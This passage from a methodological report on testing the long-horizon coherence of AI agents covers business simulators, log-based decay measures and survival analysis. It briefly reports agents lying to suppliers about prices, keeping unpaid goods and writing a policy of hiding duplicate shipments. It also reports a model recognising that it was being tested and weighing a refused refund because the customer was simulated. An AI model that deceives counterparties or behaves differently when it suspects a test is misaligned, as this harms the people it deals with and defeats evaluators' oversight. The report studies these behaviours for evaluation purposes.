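Other simulators give the agent a larger organisation to run. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts it in charge of a startup for one simulated year, which takes hundreds of turns, with $200,000 in initial funds. The agent assigns employees, chooses contracts and has to cover a growing payroll, while some clients try to exploit it. Each of twelve models did three runs, and only three models consistently ended with more than they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, and GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million at one eleventh of the computing cost.

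YC-Bench regularly cuts off the agent's older history, keeping only what the agent has written in its scratchpad. Scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success. This suggests that remembering earlier events matters a great deal in this test, although stronger models may simply take more notes and also make better decisions. The most common cause of bankruptcy, at 47%, was failing to recognise a hostile client. An agent with perfect memory can make that mistake on its first day, so almost half of the bankruptcies may reflect poor judgement more than lost coherence.

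In *RetailBench* (2026), the agent manages a supermarket, which involves setting prices, ordering goods, choosing suppliers, deciding what to stock and dealing with ageing stock. The simulator can run for about a thousand days, but the published test of seven models covers 180. Only a few of the models kept the shop open to the end, and even the best earned far less than an "oracle", a program that had information hidden from the agents. The paper attributes the gap to agents gathering too little evidence, making superficial decisions and lacking a consistent long-term policy. Reporting how many agents survive helps to time failures, but a closure isn't necessarily a loss of coherence, because a supermarket can also close when its manager is consistently bad at pricing.

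*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has the longest simulation here, a startup that runs for 500 days. Its agents write programs that query the company's databases and operate its management tools. The strongest agents wrote code to forecast how many customers would leave and how much cash would remain. Because the test demands so much programming and analysis, a failure in it is harder to attribute to lost coherence than a failure in a vending business.

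| Environment | Business | Simulated length | Runs per model | Point of comparison | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench (2025) | Vending machine | Up to 222 days | 5 | One person | $2,218 from $500 |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Vending machine | 1 year | 5 or 6 | Estimate of about $63,000 | $16,484 from $500 |
| MerchantBench | Online shop | 365 days | 3 in each of two scaffolds | Three people and a rule-based program | 59,460 yuan from 3,000, or 27.3% of the human mean |
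| YC-Bench | Startup | 1 year | 3 | Starting capital | $1.27 million from $200,000 |
| RetailBench | Supermarket | 180 days | Not compared here | Oracle program | Far below the oracle |
| CEO-Bench | Startup | 500 days | Not compared here | Not compared here | Not compared here |

### Whether money measures coherence

Nearly all of these tests rank agents by money. A balance is a single number that needs no judge, and a long breakdown will usually reduce it. Both human baselines are also in money, so it is easy to see how far behind the agents are. But money is an imperfect measure of coherence, since a coherent agent can end up poor and an incoherent one fairly rich.

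Under the original Vending-Bench's scoring, an agent that gives up immediately keeps most of its starting money and can finish ahead of one that works hard but loses money on bad prices. At least one of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs sold nothing, yet all of its runs finished with at least $476. GPT-4o sold an average of 258 items per run and finished with an average of $335. Something similar happened with real money in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where AI agents ran small businesses. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with no sales and an average loss of $89, as Faisal reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026).

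MerchantBench allows a better test, because Shi and colleagues also ran a simple program that follows fixed rules. Each day it removes products that haven't sold for a week or that have supplier problems, and fills the empty slots with products matching keywords in the daily market report. This program can't forget its task, lose interest in it or decide that the business is dead. The activity column below shows what share of its chances to act each operator used in its quietest 30 days.

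| Operator | Final net assets (yuan) | Activity in the quietest 30 days | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 217,610 | 100% | 8,311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, richer scaffold | 59,460 | 22.2% | 1,366 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, richer scaffold | 52,930 | 66.1% | 4,831 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal scaffold | 40,890 | 99.4% | 7,257 |
| Kimi K2.6, minimal scaffold | 24,990 | 10.6% | 1,228 |
| Rule-based program | 24,480 | 100% | 3,236 |
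| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, minimal scaffold | 6,560 | 30.6% | 660 |

More activity didn't mean more money. The program never missed a chance to act, but earned only 11% of what the humans did. Kimi K2.6 in the minimal scaffold, the least active setup, earned about the same. Qwen3.7-Max earned more than twice as much, even though it ignored most of its chances to act in its quietest month. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 29% more in the richer scaffold, where it was less active.

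Across all 16 pairs of model and scaffold, the correlation between this activity figure and final net assets is about 0.31, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. It rises to 0.53 when Qwen3.7-Max in the richer scaffold is excluded, so one unusual pair strongly affects the result. Shi and colleagues do find that agents which used their tools more and tried more products tended to earn more, but with a wide spread, so activity probably helps an agent that can make good use of it.

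A high balance can't rule out a serious failure, so Qwen3.7-Max may still have been incoherent during its quiet months. Its activity fell from 62% of chances in one quarter to 37% in another, which Shi and colleagues count as a loss of operational coherence. It could have earned even more by staying active, and the humans' results show that far more was available.

The recent Claude models illustrate the opposite problem, since their low scores may come from a lack of business skill. Claude Opus 4.8 did so much worse on Vending-Bench 2 than Opus 4.7 that Andon Labs first suspected a fault in the test. In a 2026 talk, Petersson said he had found a likely explanation in Anthropic's documentation, where Anthropic states that it removed a part of the training that was meant to teach business skills. Nobody has tested this by training the model both ways, but if he is right, the balance fell without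 any loss of coherence.

Claude Fable 5.2 can do engineering work for days but came only twelfth. According to Andon Labs' account, relayed by 新智元, the agent placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods. Its memory also fell short. It recognized that it was in a test, recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales, and suspected that a supplier's closure and a customer's complaint were set up. The balance of $9,628 combines the effects of all these problems. Weak bargaining is a lack of skill, poor memory can cause a loss of coherence, and suspicion of the test is neither.

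An agent can also raise its balance by being dishonest. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that it used to pay those lower prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes. These actions are all consistent with maximising the balance, and keeping a written policy of deceit is, if anything, a sign of good long-term coherence.

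Andon Labs' rule for identifying lies is also useful for measuring coherence. Models often misremember prices, so the company counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. The business's balance doesn't distinguish misconduct from a failure to keep track of the facts, but someone coding the transcripts can use the second test to help separate them. A wrong price in an email is misconduct if the reasoning shows that it was intentional, and may be a tracking failure if there is no sign of intent.

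The codebook is best for deciding whether a failure happened, and money for judging how much damage it did. To compare the coherence of two models, a tester can also compare each model with itself. For example, the tester could save the state of the shop on day 200, let the original agent continue, and give a copy of the shop to a fresh agent with the same model and scaffold and a short written briefing. Both agents have the same business skills and face the same customers, so if the fresh agent earns clearly more over the next month, the long history has probably harmed the original one.

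### What to look for in an environment

The state of the business should persist, so that the agent's earlier decisions affect its later work. Otherwise, a year of simulated work is only a long series of short tasks. The agent's cash provides some persistence in every simulator above, and MerchantBench's star rating adds a reputation that takes months to repair. The tester should also check that the business suffers when the agent neglects it, for example because old products become less visible. If the business can run itself, the tester can't distinguish an agent that has stopped working from one that has nothing to do.

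Some consequences of the agent's decisions should arrive late, because linking today's complaint to last week's decision is a large part of long-term coherence. But the delay should still leave the agent time to respond. In a 365-day run, a delay of one or two weeks leaves time for dozens of corrections.

A human baseline shows whether an agent fails because of its own weaknesses or because the task is too hard. MerchantBench is ahead of the others on this, even with only three participants. An oracle is a poor substitute because it has information that the agents lack, so its lead over them doesn't show that a person in their position could have done better. A rule-based program is easy to add and shows how much money steady work earns without any judgement.

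The greatest weakness of the published tests is their small number of runs. If an agent breaks down in one run out of five, the chance of seeing no breakdown is 51% with three runs, 33% with five and about 1% with twenty. Few runs also make averages imprecise. Qwen3.7-Max's three runs in the richer scaffold had a standard deviation of 55.1% of their mean, so the standard error of that mean is roughly 19,000 yuan. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is only 6,530 yuan, so its first place could easily be luck.

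The cost of a run depends heavily on the model. Andon Labs puts a simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 at $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Twenty runs would cost about $2,100 with GPT-6 Sol and $16,200 with GPT-6 Astra. A tester with a limited budget will usually learn more about breakdowns from twenty runs of one model than from four runs each of five models.

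Descriptions of public simulators also end up in models' training data, a weakness that became apparent with Fable 5.2. Petersson reports that a Fable model considered refusing a refund because the customer was simulated and couldn't be harmed. A tester can make a model less likely to recognize the simulator by changing the names, prices and type of business, and should search the logs for any mention of a test.

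Finally, the environment should record every tool call with its time, the agent's notes, and the state of the business at regular intervals, so that coders can judge coherence separately from the score. Vending-Bench 2 has results for more than 60 models, so it is the best place to compare a new model's business performance with that of others. MerchantBench is better for measuring coherence because its code is public, it has human and rule-based baselines, and its published results already include activity over time. A tester would mainly need to add more runs and a codebook.

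## Computing measures of decay from the agent's logs

A tester can use a codebook to find when a single run failed. To find out whether an agent gets worse on longer jobs, the tester also has to condense many runs into a few numbers. Researchers have proposed several formulas for this. Most need only the log of tool calls and a score for each task. Some turn out to measure something other than this decline, so each is worth trying on a small example first.

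### Succeeding every time

Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of *k* independent attempts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, introduced it for jobs where the agent has to get the same request right every time. If a tester runs a task *n* times and *c* of the runs succeed, the estimate is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

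where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Suppose the shop agent does a restocking job five times and succeeds four times. There are ten ways to choose two of the five runs, and in six of them both runs succeeded, so pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the success rate would give 0.64, and this shortcut is too high on average.

The tester computes pass^k for each task before averaging over tasks. In Yao and colleagues' retail test, GPT-4o had a mean success rate of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had had a 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

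The measure still separates current models. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and Kimi-K3 in 57.4%, a gap of nine points. Their pass^20 scores, the share of tasks completed in all 20 attempts, were 47.5% and 17.6%, a gap of 30 points.

Repeating a task doesn't make up for having few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that with *M* tasks and *N* attempts at each, the variance of the mean success rate is

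(τ² + *q*/*N*) / *M*

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rate between tasks, and *q* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) across tasks, where *p* is a task's true success rate. More attempts at each task shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 results as independent gave 2.5 points, which would make many chance differences between models look real.

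Because a simulated shop has no natural pass mark, a tester can choose one, such as reaching day 90 without a serious failure. Pass^3 is then the chance that three runs all meet it. A survival curve is needed to show when the unsuccessful runs failed, since pass^3 leaves that out.

### How success falls with task length

The effects of job length and repeated attempts compound. Suppose an agent completes a one-day job 90% of the time, so its pass^3, the chance that three attempts all succeed, is 73%. If a four-day job is like four of those days in a row, a single attempt succeeds 66% of the time and pass^3 falls to 28%.

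In *Beyond pass@1* (March 2026), Khanal and colleagues measured how task length affects success on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four groups by how long they take a person, and ran ten open-weight models three times on each task in two scaffolds, for 23,392 runs in all. In the simpler scaffold, mean success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium and 50.5% on long ones. It was 52.1% on the longest tasks, which take a person more than two hours. The other scaffold added a notepad, which helped none of the models on long tasks. No run could exceed 70 steps, so the results cover tasks that take a person hours, not agents running unattended for weeks. Stronger models have also appeared since the study.

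Khanal and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that success falls faster than it would if every step carried the same independent risk of failure. They assume that a long task has about four times as many steps as a short one. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so under constant risk it should succeed on 0.758⁴, or 33%, of long ones, but it succeeded on 22.2%. Only one other model, GLM-4.5 Air, did worse than predicted on long tasks, and the remaining eight did better. On medium tasks, with twice as many steps as short ones, six models did worse than predicted and four did better. The comparison can't rule out decay, because raising an average success rate to a power gives too low a prediction when tasks differ in difficulty.

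The proposed explanation for the supposed excess, that errors at different steps are positively correlated, also fails, because correlation would have the opposite effect. It makes the bad runs worse but leaves more runs without any error. Suppose each of two steps fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, 81% of runs have neither. If they always occur together, 90% do.

### The slope of partial credit

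An agent that completes nine tenths of a long task gets the same zero as one that never starts. Khanal and colleagues therefore also give partial credit for the subtasks an agent completes, on a scale from 0 to 1. To summarise the decline, a tester can fit a straight line to the scores *y*₁ to *y*₄ of the four length groups. Its slope is

(−3*y*₁ − *y*₂ + *y*₃ + 3*y*₄) / 10

For programming, this is (−2.70 − 0.59 + 0.57 + 1.32) / 10 = −0.14, a loss of 14 points of credit per group.

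| Type of task | Short | Medium | Long | Very long | Slope per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 | −0.14 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 | −0.06 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 | −0.01 |

Part of the difference between the domains arises because task length is measured by how long a person would take rather than by how many steps the agent takes. Khanal and colleagues note that document tasks which take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while programming tasks that take a person just as long need 15 to 25.

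A slope is also hard to interpret without the scores. GLM-4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 8B both have a slope of about −0.08, but on the longest tasks GLM-4.5 Air earned 0.73 of the credit and Llama earned 0.07. Llama declined no faster because it started at 0.32 and could not fall far. The unit matters too. The paper's main table gives slopes of mean success between 0 and −0.002 per group, but the success rates in the same table imply slopes of −0.05 for DeepSeek V3 and −0.10 for GLM-4.5 Air. The printed values may instead be per minute of human task time.

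In a simulated business, the tester can measure decay within a single run by scoring the same checklist every week (shelf stocked, suppliers answered, bills paid, prices within the limit) and fitting a slope to the scores. This gives more direct evidence that an agent deteriorates during a run than comparing short tasks with long ones, since the long tasks may simply be harder.

### Variance depends on the mean

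Khanal and colleagues designed the Variance Amplification Factor to show whether long tasks make an agent less predictable. It divides the variance of success on the two groups of longer tasks by the variance on the two groups of shorter ones. But the variance of a result that is either 0 or 1 is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when the success rate *p* is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded on 93.9% of the shorter tasks and 83.2% of the longer ones. From these rates alone, its variances should be about 0.057 and 0.140, and its factor about 2.4, which is close to the published 2.6.

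| Model | Success, shorter tasks | Success, longer tasks | Factor implied by the two rates | Published factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.44 | 2.60 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.35 | 2.37 |
| Mistral 24B | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.31 | 0.26 |

For all ten models, the two success rates alone predict the factor to within 0.35, so the factor adds very little information. Khanal and colleagues recognise that weak models have low factors because they fail almost every time, and call a high factor a sign of capability. They mistakenly advise choosing models with both high success on long tasks and a high factor. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on both short and long tasks has a factor of 1. If its success on long tasks dropped to 90%, the factor would rise to 9.

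*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a different formula, which measures predictability one task at a time. It averages (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the success rate on one task. A task the agent completes in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one it completes half the time scores 0. The score still depends on the success rate, and a task the agent always fails scores 1, just like one it always completes. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Some of the smaller models' consistency could also come from failing the same tasks every time, so this score, too, should be reported with the mean success rate.

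### Entropy and loops

The Meltdown Onset Point is Khanal and colleagues' attempt to detect a breakdown automatically and date it to a step. A program takes the agent's last five tool calls and computes their entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the calls that went to tool *i*. The premise is that an agent's calls become erratic when it breaks down, which raises *H*. The onset is the first step at which *H* exceeds a threshold and has risen by more than a set amount. Using 1,590 runs on short tasks, Khanal and colleagues set the threshold at 1.711 bits and the required rise at zero.

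*H* ranges from 0, when all five calls go to one tool, to ln 5 (about 1.61), when they go to five different tools. With base-2 logarithms, the maximum is 2.32 bits. A tester who used natural logarithms but kept the threshold of 1.711 would never detect anything, because *H* could not reach it.

| Last five calls | Entropy in bits | Above 1.711? |
|---|---|---|
| One tool five times | 0 | No |
| Two tools in turn (A, B, A, B, A) | 0.97 | No |
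| Three tools, two of them twice | 1.52 | No |
| Four tools, one of them twice | 1.92 | Yes |
| Five different tools | 2.32 | Yes |

The threshold therefore amounts to using at least four different tools in five calls. The agents in the simpler scaffold had seven tools. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, searches the web, opens a page and writes down what it found can trigger the detector while working well. In Arigbabu (2026), *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, an agent that plans study courses succeeded in all six of its runs, and every run had an entropy of 2.32 bits, the maximum for five steps.

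Loops have the opposite problem, because an agent that repeats one call, or alternates between two, stays far below the threshold. Khanal and colleagues describe a spiral as one tool called repeatedly with slightly different inputs. If the program counts only tool names, such a spiral has zero entropy. If it counts a call with new inputs as a different call, reading five files in a row gives the maximum entropy. The low detection rates suggest that they counted names, since most working agents make five different calls in a row at some point.

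The paper's most surprising finding is that stronger models break down more often. On the longest tasks, the detector found a breakdown in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs, 13% of MiniMax M2.5's and 4% of Kimi K2.5's, and in none of the other seven models' runs. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try ambitious plans that sometimes spiral out of control. That may well happen, but the detector could produce the same ranking even if it didn't. Strong models use a wider range of tools and may also keep working for longer, and both could trigger the detector more often. Its median onset on the longest tasks was step 17 for DeepSeek V3 and step 24 for MiniMax M2.5, so a shorter run could end before a breakdown was detected. Weak models that loop don't trigger the detector, and the software stopped any run that made the same call three times within six steps. The detector found no breakdowns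 in Llama 3.1 8B's runs on the longest tasks, though the model failed 92% of those tasks.

Part of the finding is therefore probably an artefact. The size of that part is unknown because Khanal and colleagues left the comparison with human labels to future work. A tester could measure it by having coders read a random sample of each model's runs, including runs with and without a detection, and by comparing models over the same number of steps.

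Loops are easy to count in an agent's logs. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one with the same inputs and gets the same result. Across the six models in the study, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%. Looping could cause failures, or agents could loop because a task is already too hard for them.

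Repetition alone doesn't prove anything is wrong. In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), an agent repeated steps on 159 of 334 tasks, even when the first two times it took an action in a given situation weren't counted. It still completed 24 of those 159 tasks. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), which looks for defects in the work of programming agents, exempts test reruns, commands whose output changes over time, and deliberate batches. A measure of repetition for a shop agent needs to exempt its morning check of its bank balance in the same way.

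### Activity in the quietest month

The activity figures for MerchantBench come from a measure that Shi and colleagues call the Sustained Window Rate. With two chances to act per simulated day, called decision windows, there are 60 in 30 days. Let *a*ⱼ be 1 if the agent makes at least one call to the shop's tools in window *j*, and 0 if it doesn't. The rate is the lowest share of active windows in any 30-day stretch:

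SWR = minₛ (*a*ₛ + *a*ₛ₊₁ + … + *a*ₛ₊₅₉) / 60

The Sustained Window Rate is the share of windows an agent uses in its least active 30 days. An agent that uses 48 of the 60 windows in that period scores 80%. Calls that only end the window don't count, so an agent that just waits for the next day is inactive. Using the least active period makes a late collapse obvious. An agent that acts in every window for 335 days and then stops for the last 30 has an average activity of 92% but a Sustained Window Rate of 0.

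The minimum also exaggerates ordinary variation. If an agent acts in each window with a constant probability of 80%, the share of windows in which it acts over a given 30 days has a standard deviation of about five points. The lowest share among hundreds of overlapping 30-day stretches will typically be ten points or more below 80%. A tester should also plot activity month by month to see whether the quiet stretch is part of a decline.

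A single call of any kind makes a window active, so a script that checks the balance twice a day would score 100%. In the minimal scaffold, supplier checks rose from 14% to 34% of Qwen3.7-Max's remaining tool calls as it stopped looking for new products, but counting active windows would not reveal that change.

### What to log and report

No single formula covers all the ways an agent can lose coherence. An agent that keeps calling "wait for next day" has an entropy of 0 and its activity falls to zero, but it isn't looping by Chen, Singh and colleagues' definition, because each call returns a new date. An agent that orders the same coffee twice by mistake has normal figures for entropy, loops and activity. A minimum report therefore needs five kinds of figures, with the first four broken down by week or month.

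| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Activity | Share of decision windows with a useful call, and share of duties done by their deadline |
| Contradictions with recorded state | Orders, payments and factual statements that conflict with the database at that moment, per 100 actions |
| Invalid calls | Share of the agent's messages without a call that the software can run |
| Partial credit | Share of the weekly checklist completed |
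| Worst run | Lowest result, printed beside the mean and the number of runs |

Contradictions take the most work to count, but they come closest to the definition of coherence. The software has to save the state of the business whenever the agent acts, so that a program can compare the action with that state. If the agent emails a supplier that an order never came, the program checks the delivery record. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid actions that changed the database. Checking the final message or the validity of the calls would not have exposed these failures. The researchers caught them by comparing the final state with the required one and checking for changes nobody had asked for.

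Invalid calls are easy to count, but the rate should be calculated per message rather than per tool call, because an agent that writes only prose, as o3-mini did during its breakdown, would otherwise contribute nothing to the figure. It also helps to record the share of failed calls that exactly copy an earlier failed call, which *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) calls the exact repeat rate. If 9 of 12 failed calls are copies, the rate is 75%, and the agent is ignoring its error messages. If none are copies, the agent may be making reasonable guesses.

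The worst run should appear alongside the mean because a few disasters may barely change an average. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason, since an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still score highly. But a larger set of runs is more likely to include a rare disaster, so comparing the worst of three runs of one model with the worst of twenty of another will usually favour the model with fewer runs.

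## Estimating the time to the first serious failure

Once coders have dated the first serious failure in each run, the tester can estimate how long the agent is likely to last. Some runs end without a serious failure, so they have no date to include in an average. Survival analysis is a set of methods for handling such cases. Doctors use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and engineers use it when some machines are still running. It also works for agents.

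### Ten runs of a shop

Suppose a tester runs the shop agent ten times, with each run planned to last 30 days. Four runs have a serious failure, on days 4, 9, 17 and 26. A power cut ends another run on day 12, before anything has gone wrong. The other five reach day 30 without a serious failure.

The average failure day is 14. This badly understates how long the agent lasts because it ignores the six runs that didn't fail, and it could never exceed 30 however good the agent was. The share of clean runs is a better measure, but it depends on how the run that stopped on day 12 is counted. The share is 60% if that run counts as a success, 50% if it counts as a failure, and 56% if it is dropped.

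Statisticians call that run censored, because its failure time is known only to be later than day 12. The five clean runs are also censored, at day 30. The standard method for such data, published by Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier in 1958, includes each run until it fails or is censored. On each day with a failure, the tester counts the *n* runs still going without a failure and the *d* that fail that day, then multiplies the survival estimate so far by 1 − *d*/*n*.

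| Day | Runs at risk | Failures | Share that get through the day | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 17 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.69 |
| 26 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.57 |

Only seven runs are at risk on day 17 because the censored run is no longer counted. The last column is the survival curve, the estimated share of runs with no serious failure by each day. It stays at 0.57 until day 30, so the agent has an estimated 57% chance of running for a month without a serious failure. Since the curve never falls to 50%, the tester can't estimate the median time to failure. The tester can instead use the area under the curve, which gives an average of 23.4 days before the first serious failure, out of the first 30.

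These estimates are imprecise. Greenwood's formula, which *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) also uses for its agents, gives the standard error of the survival estimate *S* as

*S* · √( Σ *d* / (*n*(*n* − *d*)) )

With ten runs, the standard error is 0.16, so the 95% interval is about 0.25 to 0.89, which is too wide to tell a poor agent from a good one.

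In a much larger example, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran 84,540 trials of a game based on the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which children can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and stop, or keep waiting for a larger one. Taking the small reward counted as failure, although the rules allowed it, so the game tests patience more than coherence. About 82% of agents waited to the end, and Bogdanov and colleagues treated these runs as censored. All of the censoring happened at step 20, so the Kaplan-Meier curve was the same as the share of agents still waiting. The two differ only when some runs stop early for reasons other than failure.

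### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. To estimate it, the tester divides the number of failures by the time the agents spent at risk. The ten runs total 4 + 9 + 17 + 26 + 12 + (5 × 30) = 218 agent-days, so four failures give a hazard of about 1.8% per day, or one failure every 54.5 agent-days on average.

This estimate is much longer than the misleading average of 14 days, but it depends on the hazard being constant. A rough way to check that is to calculate the hazard separately for each third of the month.

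| Days | Failures | Agent-days at risk | Hazard per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 2 | 93 | 2.2% |
| 11–20 | 1 | 69 | 1.4% |
| 21–30 | 1 | 56 | 1.8% |

There is no clear trend, but each row has only one or two failures, so only a very large trend would be visible. A constant hazard also predicts that 58% of runs survive the month (e^(−30/54.5)), close to the Kaplan-Meier estimate of 57%.

The precision of the hazard estimate depends on the number of failures, not the number of runs. With four failures, the 95% interval for the mean time between failures is 21 to 200 days. The central estimate of 54.5 days is longer than any run in the test, so using it to predict the second month assumes that no new kinds of failure appear after day 30.

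That assumption can fail. In *ReLiveGym* (2026), which tests agents on several weeks of replayed real events, an agent running on a Claude Haiku model had to deliver a daily digest. It worked normally for a week and then slept for three weeks. A one-week test would have recorded no failure. A hundred such tests would total 700 agent-days but provide no data on the second week.

### Which runs to treat as censored

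The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that a censored run was no more likely to fail soon than the runs that continued. A power cut meets this condition, but a limit on the number of messages may not. The original Vending-Bench stopped after 2,000 messages, and a stuck agent can use hundreds of messages in a few simulated days. If the tester measures time in simulated days, many of the runs that reach the limit early will be in trouble, and treating them as ordinary censored runs will make the agent look more reliable than it is.

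It is often unclear whether to count a crash as a failure or censor the run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent, and the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A provider outage would be a good reason to censor a run, but a content filter is a less clear one because it may be responding to something the agent wrote. The codebook should list the reasons for censoring before the test, and the tester can report how much the doubtful cases affect the survival estimate. Survival at day 30 would be 0.50 if the run that ended on day 12 had really failed that day, and 0.60 if it would have stayed clean.

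The survival curve also depends on whether testers date a failure from its onset or from its visible damage. In 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude annotate, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the symptom was 67% of the run. Part of this gap comes from their method, which dated the symptom to the final wrong output or the end of the run. Still, a shop with no visible damage on day 30 may contain a failure that began on day 25, and coders who date onsets should look for such failures. A tester who dates only visible damage will get a longer survival time for the same agent.

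### When no run fails

If all 30 test runs finish without a failure, the estimated failure rate is zero, which is too optimistic. An agent that fails in a share *p* of runs has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of completing *n* runs without a failure. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. After 30 runs without a failure, a failure rate of up to about 10% is compatible with the data at the usual 95% confidence level.

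Bringing this limit down to 1% takes about 300 clean runs. The approximation is poor for very small samples, where the tester should solve the equation exactly. Each model did five runs in the original Vending-Bench, and if all five were clean, the limit would be 45%.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the job the agent will later do. Thirty runs with the same honest suppliers don't give an upper bound on the failure rate with dishonest ones.

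### Ord's half-life

Few testers have enough long runs to estimate a hazard directly, so researchers have tried to learn about it from METR's results on shorter tasks. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of length *t* is then

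*S*(*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/*T*₅₀)

where *T*₅₀ is the 50% time horizon. Ord calls this the agent's half-life, by analogy with a radioactive atom, which is equally likely to decay in the next minute however long it has existed. But *t* is human task time, not the time for which the agent runs.

This is the *p*ⁿ rule for independent steps, with minutes of human work in place of steps, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The model also predicts that the agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as the half-life, 90% of the time on tasks about a seventh as long, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long.

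Ord compared the first of these predictions with METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The 80% horizon was about a quarter of the 50% horizon instead of the predicted third, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. The model fitted human results less well. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, but noted that the data combined people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

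### Hamilton's falling hazard

Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, the shape *k*:

*S*(*t*) = (1/2)^((*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's model. If *k* is greater than 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does for machines that wear out. If *k* is less than 1, the hazard falls. At *k* = 0.6, it drops by about a quarter each time *t* doubles.

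Hamilton found shapes between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), writing that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was persuaded because the shape was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone didn't persuade him, since a more flexible curve always fits at least as well as a simpler one.

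The curve's shape makes a large difference far from the half-life. The table compares three curves with the same 50% horizon: a constant-hazard curve, a Weibull curve with shape parameter 0.6, and a log-logistic curve (the type METR uses) that is as steep as the Weibull curve at the 50% point.

| Task length, in half-lives | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
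| 0.1 | 93.3% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| 0.5 | 70.7% | 63.3% | 64.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 11% | 17% |
| 100 | Practically 0% | 0.002% | 2.1% |

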